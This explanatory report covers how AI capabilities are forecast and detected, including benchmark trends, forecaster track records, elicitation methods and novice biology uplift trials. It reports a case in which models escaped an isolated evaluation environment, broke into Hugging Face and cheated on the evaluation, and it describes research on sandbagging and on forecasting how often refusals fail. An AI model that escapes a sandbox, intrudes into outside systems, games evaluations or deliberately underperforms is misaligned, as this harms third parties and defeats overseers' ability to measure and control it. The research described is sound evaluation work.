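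The Epoch scores can avoid the ceiling because harder benchmarks can extend their scale. Ho and colleagues found that capability on this scale predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Under their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, close to Anthropic's reading. They fitted the conversion to METR's horizons, so this isn't independent confirmation. Their forecast implies a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

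### From a general trend to a particular capability

A capability score of 4.4 would be little help to the engineer who worries about mismatches between filters and servers. As with a forecast of loss, she would still need her own test, and she would have to estimate the test's difficulty and slope to predict when the general trend will pass it.

Suppose the best current model finds one of the forty mismatches, a score of 2.5%. If her test has a slope of 3, the model is 1.22 units short of the capability needed for 50%, and at 0.55 units a year it will get there in 2.2 years. If the slope is 6, it will take 1.1 years. A single low score is compatible with either slope. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their results. Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, where the curve is almost flat, and the researchers think their method probably overestimates how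 hard those benchmarks are. If it does, a forecaster who relied on the estimates would expect the scores to rise later than they will.

Models with equal overall capability can also be good at different things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predicted scores and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies are optimising for different skills. They cite Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second pattern in the scores after general capability. He used the name "Claudiness" for this pattern of strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. The index could therefore rise on schedule whether the next model improved most at programming or at reading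 images, and that difference would matter to a security agency.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict scores on particular tasks from the general trend. They compared six methods on 38 models by backtesting, which means using older results to predict newer ones that are already known. They then used release dates to predict each model's Elo rating, a measure derived from people's choices between pairs of answers, and used the rating to predict its scores as an agent in software, cybersecurity and machine learning research. For SWE-bench Verified, they forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of problems and agents with little elicitation would solve 54%.

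The first figure was somewhat too high and the second much too low. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the best results at the turn of the year. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, the same model solved about 74% with a minimal harness, which is probably the closest match to "little elicitation". Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they ignored recent gains from using more computing time per answer, and for simple agents they were. They expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, but it was about 7.

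Faults in the benchmark may also have lowered the top score. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and reported in February 2026 that at least 59% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored below 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised their scores.

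### A virology level that forecasters placed in the 2030s

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on whether language models could help people cause epidemics. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The experts came from biology and biosecurity, and 59% of them had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. Superforecasters are people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

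The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study in which participants estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how this risk would change in thirteen scenarios, each of which assumed that language models had reached a stated level of capability. In one scenario, models had matched the score of the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why virology experiments go wrong and how to fix them.

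The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best team. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

Participants also forecast when models would reach these levels, and the median respondent put the virology level after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers arranged the comparison with human teams only after seeing how strongly this level affected the risk estimates. Working with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute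 thinks models had probably also reached a second level, on long written questions about biological threats.

This was a large error, but the respondents lacked important information. According to TIME, they did not know that SecureBio was already testing models on virology problems. OpenAI had also announced o3 in December 2024, around the time the survey began, but did not release it until April. The respondents may therefore have been predicting a capability that already existed, in which case knowing more about current models would have helped them more than better foresight.

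The risk estimates need to be read more cautiously than the finding that forecasters got the timing wrong. TIME's headline on the study said that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, but the 1.5% is a conditional estimate from people who expected AI to take years to reach the virology level. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s may assume that a model achieving it will also have many other abilities of that period. If a model achieves it early without those abilities, the estimate no longer applies in the same way. Forecasts of such rare events also can't be checked against a handful of outcomes. Finally, o3 answered questions about laboratory work, which doesn't show that a novice using it could do the work.

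Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested that step in a randomised trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus widely used in laboratories. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

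In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of equal size, that is about five successes in the internet group and four in the group with models. A modest benefit is still possible, since a true success rate of 10% with models would produce four or fewer successes about one time in ten, but the result almost rules out a true rate of 27%.

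The virologists made the largest errors, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, against 8% and 16% for the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and that this is one noisy result. Still, people who thought about the same dangers in 2025 expected models to answer the hard virology questions much later than they did, and to help novices in the laboratory much more than they did.

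### The wider record

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks. One of these, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. They overestimated progress on another benchmark, which measures how accurately image classifiers label pictures deliberately altered to fool them.

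In 2022 FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how 170 people, about half superforecasters and half subject experts, made their own forecasts, then discussed them with others of the same type and could revise them. They estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

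The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey of a standing panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey round on the automation of AI research. The panel's experts forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, but the best model reached 33%.

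| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecasters expected progress to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Chance of AI reaching olympiad gold standard by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| When a model matches the best virology team | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Too slow |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 14% | 33% | Too slow |
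| Novices with models who complete the laboratory tasks, 2025 | 27% | 5.2% | Too fast |

People who forecast scores on difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning have mostly underestimated progress, sometimes by a wide margin. Forecasters overestimated progress in the laboratory trial, the only row about what people can do with a model. Five rows are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a forecaster shouldn't correct every estimate in the same direction.

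### Why the forecasts missed

Forecasters often start from an outdated picture of what models can do, because surveys take months to run and publish, and developers know about their new models before anyone else does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters on its panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. A simple remedy is to test the best available models on the exact question just before asking people to forecast it. In the virology case, this would have measured the capability directly and made the forecast unnecessary.

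The choice of benchmark also affects forecasts. Researchers like to ask about tests that current models fail, where a score of 5% gives little indication of how fast scores will rise. Popular benchmarks also attract effort, and companies had a reason to train models for MATH once it became a standard measure of reasoning. No comparable effort went into helping novices grow cells in a laboratory, and an average person improves more slowly than a model does.

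Some forecasting questions resolve only under strict conditions, so forecasters must predict whether those conditions will be met as well as whether the capability will arrive. Google DeepMind had the olympiad's own coordinators grade its solutions, while OpenAI relied on former medallists. A question that required official grading would have counted only Google DeepMind's result. Similarly, if no comparable human team had taken the virology test, a model could have reached the required level without anyone being able to confirm it. Strict conditions tend to delay resolution, so a late forecast may reflect doubts about the conditions rather than the capability. FRI's panel also forecasts when most of its own members will agree that general AI exists, a question that resolves on their agreement.

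Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar, and different classes can lead to very different forecasts. Someone who looked at the slow early progress on MATH would have expected a low score in 2022, while someone who looked at other language benchmarks, many of which models had mastered within a few years, would have expected a higher one. In the laboratory trial, the superforecasters' predictions were closer to the result than the virologists', perhaps because the virologists were thinking of their own students, who have supervision and some training.

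### What a fair score would be

The medians in the table don't show how sure the forecasters were. Suppose two people both gave a median of 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro, but one saw a 10% chance of a score above 18% and the other saw a 10% chance of a score above 40%. A score of 33% should have astonished only the first. A quantile score reflects this difference. For a 90th percentile forecast, the penalty is 0.9 for every percentage point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for every point by which it falls short. The first person's penalty is 13.5 and the second's is 0.7. Parry and colleagues ranked their respondents with scores of this general kind across twelve questions.

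Forecasts of arrival dates can also look too slow because early arrivals are counted first. Suppose a perfect forecaster names a hundred capabilities and gives each an even chance of arriving by 2030. By 2026 perhaps ten have arrived, all before the stated date, and the other ninety are still open. Anyone who counts only the settled cases will conclude that this forecaster is always too slow. The olympiad and virology results came to light in this way, as early arrivals. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid this bias because they resolve on that date however fast progress is. In the record above, forecasts on such questions erred in both directions.

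A fair test of forecasters would collect every question they answered, including dull ones and those still open, and compare their answers with a simple alternative such as extending the trend. It should also not treat related results as independent. Reasoning models improved scores in mathematics, programming and science at about the same time, so a forecaster who failed to foresee them could get a dozen benchmarks wrong because of one mistake.

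### Language models as forecasters

If language models could forecast AI progress well, governments could ask them about thousands of capabilities at little cost. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. The newest model was GPT-5.4. In the test, called CUSP, models predict whether an advance will happen by a given date, which method will achieve it and when it will become public. The main results use advances that came after each model's training data ended.

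GPT-5.4 chose the right method from four options 79% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, it was right 49% of the time, and no model did better than 53%. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. All six models were overconfident on these questions.

The models usually predicted dates that were too late, with a median error of 4 months for the best of them and 26 months for GPT-4o. For example, Wu and colleagues told models in April 2026 that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use, was 79.6%, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. Missing background knowledge seems to explain only part of the error. Letting GPT-5.4 search for information from before its cutoff raised its score on dates by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while unrestricted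 search, which could find the answer, raised it by a further 0.44.

The test exaggerates the models' tendency to guess too late. Every advance in the date questions had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so it could guess at most about seven months too early, but it could guess many years too late. Even a model with sensible uncertainty would mostly guess too late on questions chosen this way. The OSWorld example doesn't have this flaw, because nobody knew the answer when Wu and colleagues wrote the question, but it is only one case.

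Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI. People were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and they were also better at predicting dates. However, many of the advances had already happened when people made their predictions. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, but a participant could have absorbed the general direction of the field without recalling a particular paper. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and the comparison doesn't show how people would do against GPT-5.4 or its successors.

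## Detecting a capability that a model already has

When the virology forecasters predicted a capability for some year after 2030, a model may already have had it. Someone has to test an existing model to find out what it can do, and testers usually learn much more from a success than from a failure.

### What a success and a failure show

When a model succeeds at a task and coincidence doesn't explain the success, the model has the capability, at least under the conditions of the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in an isolated environment. By OpenAI's preliminary account, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out, moved from system to system and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information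 that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident was enough, without a further benchmark, to establish that these models could break into a real company in that setup.

A failure may reflect only weak elicitation. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on the test's detection rate, d, which is the share of models with the capability that the test would reveal. If the probability that the model has the capability was q before the test, then after a failure it is

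q(1 − d)/(1 − qd)

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that her company's new model can find mismatches between filters and servers. If her test would reveal the skill in 30% of the models that have it, a score of zero should lower her estimate only to 41%. If it would reveal the skill in 95% of them, the same score should lower her estimate to about 5%.

Even a model that does well on a test may lack the capability that people worry about. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, asked for tests that could "rule in" a serious risk, meaning tests so demanding that a strong score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. As an example of a test that fell short, it gave Cybench, a set of security exercises that did not directly test whether a model could discover the kind of unknown flaw that elite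 attackers use.

### How much elicitation can add

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to compare ways of improving a model after training. A gain of five points on one benchmark may mean more than five points on another, so they converted each gain into training compute. If a model trained with compute C does as well with a technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

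For example, Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks of facts and mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20. They made similar estimates for other techniques:

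| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
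| An agent harness | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on carefully cleaned technical text, then taking the most common of many answers | Over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, over 6 on two science benchmarks | About 10% | Over 64 times for mathematics, over 16 for science |

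People outside the company that trained the model can afford many of these techniques. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million, and 0.1% of that is $50,000.

They ran no experiments and took their comparisons from other researchers' papers, where the models sometimes differed in more than the technique, so they have little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also mostly specific to one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to help with everything. The estimates are also dated. Developers have since trained many models to reason at length before answering, so asking a current model to think step by step probably adds much less than it once did.

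Harnesses can still make a large difference to a model's score. In 2026 a change of harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a more elaborate harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified by only about 7 points. Evaluators therefore can't correct for weak elicitation by adding the same amount to every score.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer instead, so that protective measures begin at a capability level below the one thought dangerous. Its size would have to depend on improvements nobody has made yet. In 2025, Open Philanthropy still listed as open questions how to measure the gains from elicitation and which advances should lead evaluators to retest a released model.

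### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

Evaluators rarely know their test's detection rate, because they don't know which models have the capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. The researchers trained each model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One model could program well, but without the password it wrote code like a model with one-seventh as many parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

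The researchers mainly used fine-tuning, further training on a relatively small set of examples. It worked very well when the examples were good. On tasks with long written answers, a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solution can't teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that fine-tuning revealed an existing skill. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Examples from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password.

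Poor examples were less effective. Locked models trained on examples from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often gave wrong answers, did better than Llama but often remained far below their true ability, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which looked for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning on examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any model that is better at a task than the people or models available to demonstrate it.

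An evaluator who can recognise good solutions but can't write them can still use reinforcement learning. In one version of the experiment, the model wrote 640 solutions, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at explaining faults in code. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. A round of 640 contains about 64 correct solutions if one in ten is correct, but about 94% of rounds contain none if only one in 10,000 is correct.

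The engineer could use this method for mismatches, since software can check whether two programs read a message differently. But the method would work only if the model sometimes found a mismatch without help.

These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to be good at the hidden tasks, which may have made those skills unusually easy to elicit. A password is also a simple trigger, while a natural weakness may depend on context in complicated ways. In a toy task, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. The researchers also didn't test models that developers had deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning.

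A model may also score lower when it recognises a test, and researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies sandbagging with password-locked models and adds a lock that should be harder to break. This lock trains both the model's answers and its internal activity to differ when the password is absent. The paper's method looks for the components responsible by comparing a model that is holding back with one that isn't. An evaluator who doesn't know the password needs another way to stop the model holding back, so the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it. This partly recovered the hidden ability without any examples or training.

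Whether an evaluator should use fine-tuning depends on who will have the model's weights. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. A reasonable prompt can ask for a professional translation, for example, but can't contain a French–English dictionary. This definition covers what customers could do through prompts alone. If the developer plans to publish the weights, anyone could fine-tune the model, so the evaluator has to test what fine-tuning might bring out.

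### Abilities that ordinary prompts reveal late

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image-generating models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To succeed, a model had to learn that size and colour can vary separately. The researchers did nothing to hide this ability.

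With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Two other methods worked in all five runs, starting at about 6,000 steps: exaggerating the colour in the prompt, and adding or subtracting the model's internal signals for colour and size. Anyone who tested these models only with ordinary prompts would have dated the ability at least 2,000 steps too late or missed it completely.

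Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, and then both began to work at nearly the same time. This timing is evidence that changing the model's internal signals revealed the ability instead of supplying it, because a change that supplied the ability should have worked earlier too. In these runs, the ability therefore formed first, and the second stage of learning consisted mainly of connecting the prompt to it.

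Park and colleagues found a similar gap in a model trained on photographs of celebrities, none of which showed a woman in a hat. After about 500,000 training steps, they could make the model generate women in hats by changing its internal signals, but ordinary prompts still hadn't produced any by 2 million steps.

These were small image models, so the results don't show how long abilities stay hidden in large language models. But they are a reason to test partly trained models with more than one method. They also complicate the debate about emergence, because a score may rise suddenly when prompts begin to work, after the model has already learned the skill.

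### What zero successes can rule out

Good elicitation may still leave a model that succeeds only occasionally. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance of no success in n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An evaluator who has seen no success can find the value of p at which that result would have had only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, and for large n it is close to 3/n.

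| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Practically zero |

A model that fails a task a hundred times in a row may still succeed as much as about 3% of the time. If the true success rate is 1%, a hundred test runs have about a 37% chance of producing no successes. Once customers have tried the same task 10,000 times, at least one attempt will almost certainly have succeeded.

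The engineer's zero successes in forty attempts put an upper bound of about 7% on the model's success rate, but only under the conditions she tested. The bound accounts for bad luck in sampling but not for weak elicitation. Her harness couldn't run the programs, and even forty thousand failures without that ability would be very weak evidence about a model that had it.

The runs also have to be independent draws from the tasks that matter. If she had made twenty attempts at each of two pairs of programs, she would still have forty failures, but they might reflect something unusual about those two pairs.

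### From a small test to a large deployment

The previous calculation uses only the number of successes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that it will produce the output in question. They call this the elicitation probability. If customers send n prompts with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, the chance of at least one such output is

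1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

The chance that at least one prompt elicits a capability can be large even when the chance for each prompt is tiny. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is about 63%. Some prompts are also much more effective than others, and a larger deployment is more likely to include the most effective ones. A developer therefore needs to estimate the probability for prompts more effective than any it tested.

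Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability tends to grow regularly with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this law to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it to larger n.

Suppose that one prompt in a hundred has a probability Q above 0.0001%, and one in a thousand has a probability above 0.01%. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third gives 6.1, or a probability of 0.2%, for one prompt in 10,000. Two more steps give 1.7% for one in 100,000 and 6.5% for one in a million. A developer who sent each of its thousand test prompts once would probably have seen no sign of the capability.

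Most of the experiments asked how likely Claude models were to give instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers wrote a short harmful answer in advance and measured the probability the model assigned to it, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, including the ordinary ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

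An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten is imprecise but still useful to a developer whose test produced no harmful output. The greater weakness is that Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and customers' prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers change their prompts when they see what works, and customers find new uses. The researchers also tested the method only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, while widely used models handle billions of prompts a day.

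The experiments also mostly measured how often a model's refusals fail. The same reasoning should apply to rare successes at a difficult task, but these are harder to measure. To find a mismatch, a model has to take many steps and respond to what the programs do, so the engineer couldn't get its success rate from the probability of a single sentence. She would have to run the model many times and count the successes.

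### The delay between arrival and detection

Developers keep releasing better models, so evaluators who miss a capability in one model may find it in the next. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay in detection. It places dangerous capabilities on a single scale and assumes that models move up it over time. Evaluators have tests for different points on the scale, and they estimate a model's level as the highest point at which a test has detected a capability.

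Let r be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning how readily they detect danger per unit of the scale. If r is constant and models are x units past a threshold, the chance that evaluators haven't yet noticed the crossing is e<sup>−rx</sup>. The chance that they have noticed by the time models are one unit past the threshold is 86% if r = 2 and 39% if r = 0.5.

Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 on a scale that ends at 10 and let models advance by one unit per period. Evaluators notice that a model has crossed the threshold after an average of 0.5 periods with the more sensitive tests, and about 1.5 periods with tests a quarter as sensitive. With the less sensitive tests, there is also a just under 10% chance that they never notice.

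They then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests, so that sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The weaker programme now has a 40% chance of never noticing a crossing. Its average delay appears to improve, from about 1.5 periods to 1.27, but only because the average leaves out crossings that would have been detected late and are now missed. The same thing could happen in real records, because a developer can calculate delays only for capabilities it eventually found.

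Bova and colleagues recommend dividing testing effort between tests near the current estimate of what models can do and harder tests. If all the effort goes into tests above the threshold, evaluators get little warning as models approach it.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured r for a real set of tests. The mathematical model also assumes that tests never give false alarms and that adding tests steadily improves the chance of detection. The second assumption fails when tests share a fault. For example, if none of the engineer's tests lets the language model run the two programs, having ten times as many such tests would hardly shorten the delay, though a better harness might end it.

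### Capabilities that appear only with a person

Some capabilities require a person and a model to work together, so testing the model alone can't detect them and can also exaggerate them. CSIS contrasts two studies of novices in biology. In one, people using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus that people using only the internet had. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have. The other study asked people to do the laboratory work.

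That was the 153-novice trial whose result superforecasters and virologists had overestimated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that they gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

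The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit on this measure, but its result is compatible with models lowering the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%.

The trial had so few successes that it could have detected only a very large effect. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

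Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of the trial's five tasks, which also included using a pipette and measuring RNA. They estimated that access to models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) This analysis gives about an 85% chance that models help at least a little. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

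Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks. Recording only whether people finished would have hidden these differences, just as all-or-nothing scoring can hide a model's gradual progress.

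Part of the problem was how the users elicited help from the models. They could get good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A newer model might have made fewer mistakes, and a specialist might have noticed them or asked better questions.

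The trial is good evidence against the claim that models from the summer of 2025 made it easy for novices to do this work alone. But it doesn't rule out that the models doubled the success rate, and it didn't test 2026 models, people with laboratory experience, or novices who had more than eight weeks. The small difference between the groups also doesn't mean that novices can't do the work, since five people completed the core tasks using only the internet.

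Trained scientists may benefit much more than novices. CSIS describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers used language models trained on genomes to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. A success rate of about 5% was good enough because the researchers had the equipment and skill to find the working designs. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. But a trial that recruited only novices could not have detected this ability.

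## Why evaluators disagree about the same model

Evaluators can reach opposite verdicts about a model even when they look at the same results. They may mean different things by the capability, count the same outputs differently, rely on a faulty test, run the model under different conditions, or disagree about how much of the work the model did itself. It helps to know which, because further testing can expose a faulty benchmark, for example, but won't settle an argument about what a word means.

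### Rival definitions

On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

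Using OpenAI's adapter, Astra almost mastered ARC Prize's puzzle games. It used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI systems. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

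Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the system impressive but said the key question was how robust its new abilities were, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he later compared Astra with a ten-point definition of AGI and found that it met only one or two of the points.

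Other definitions imply that AGI arrived years ago. Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He thinks the first large language models were already AGI because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. But Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks today's models still need far too much text and computing power.

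| Who | What AGI requires | Has AI reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Not claimed for Astra |
| Marcus | Ten requirements | Astra meets one or two |
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of abilities, gained through language | Yes, with the first large language models |
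| Bach | Learning and reasoning better than people after reading far less | No |

These people could all accept Astra's scores and still give different answers. If they chose one definition, they would at least be arguing about evidence. To apply the charter's definition, someone would have to compare Astra with people across most kinds of paid work. Business Standard reports scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating office workflows, but these percentages don't show whether people would have done better. Tech Trenches, a newsletter, observes that OpenAI's launch materials did not show how Astra met the charter's definition.

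Some observers accuse the sceptics of changing the definition to suit themselves. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI and then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superhuman intelligence. These are presumably the ten tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. If so, Marcus didn't devise them in response to Astra, but Forrester may still be right that they demand more than most people could do.

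A few critics also questioned the evidence. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported independent researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation. Those warnings don't fit ARC Prize's description of the ARC-AGI-3 result, in which the adapter preserved the model's earlier reasoning and did not supply better instructions.

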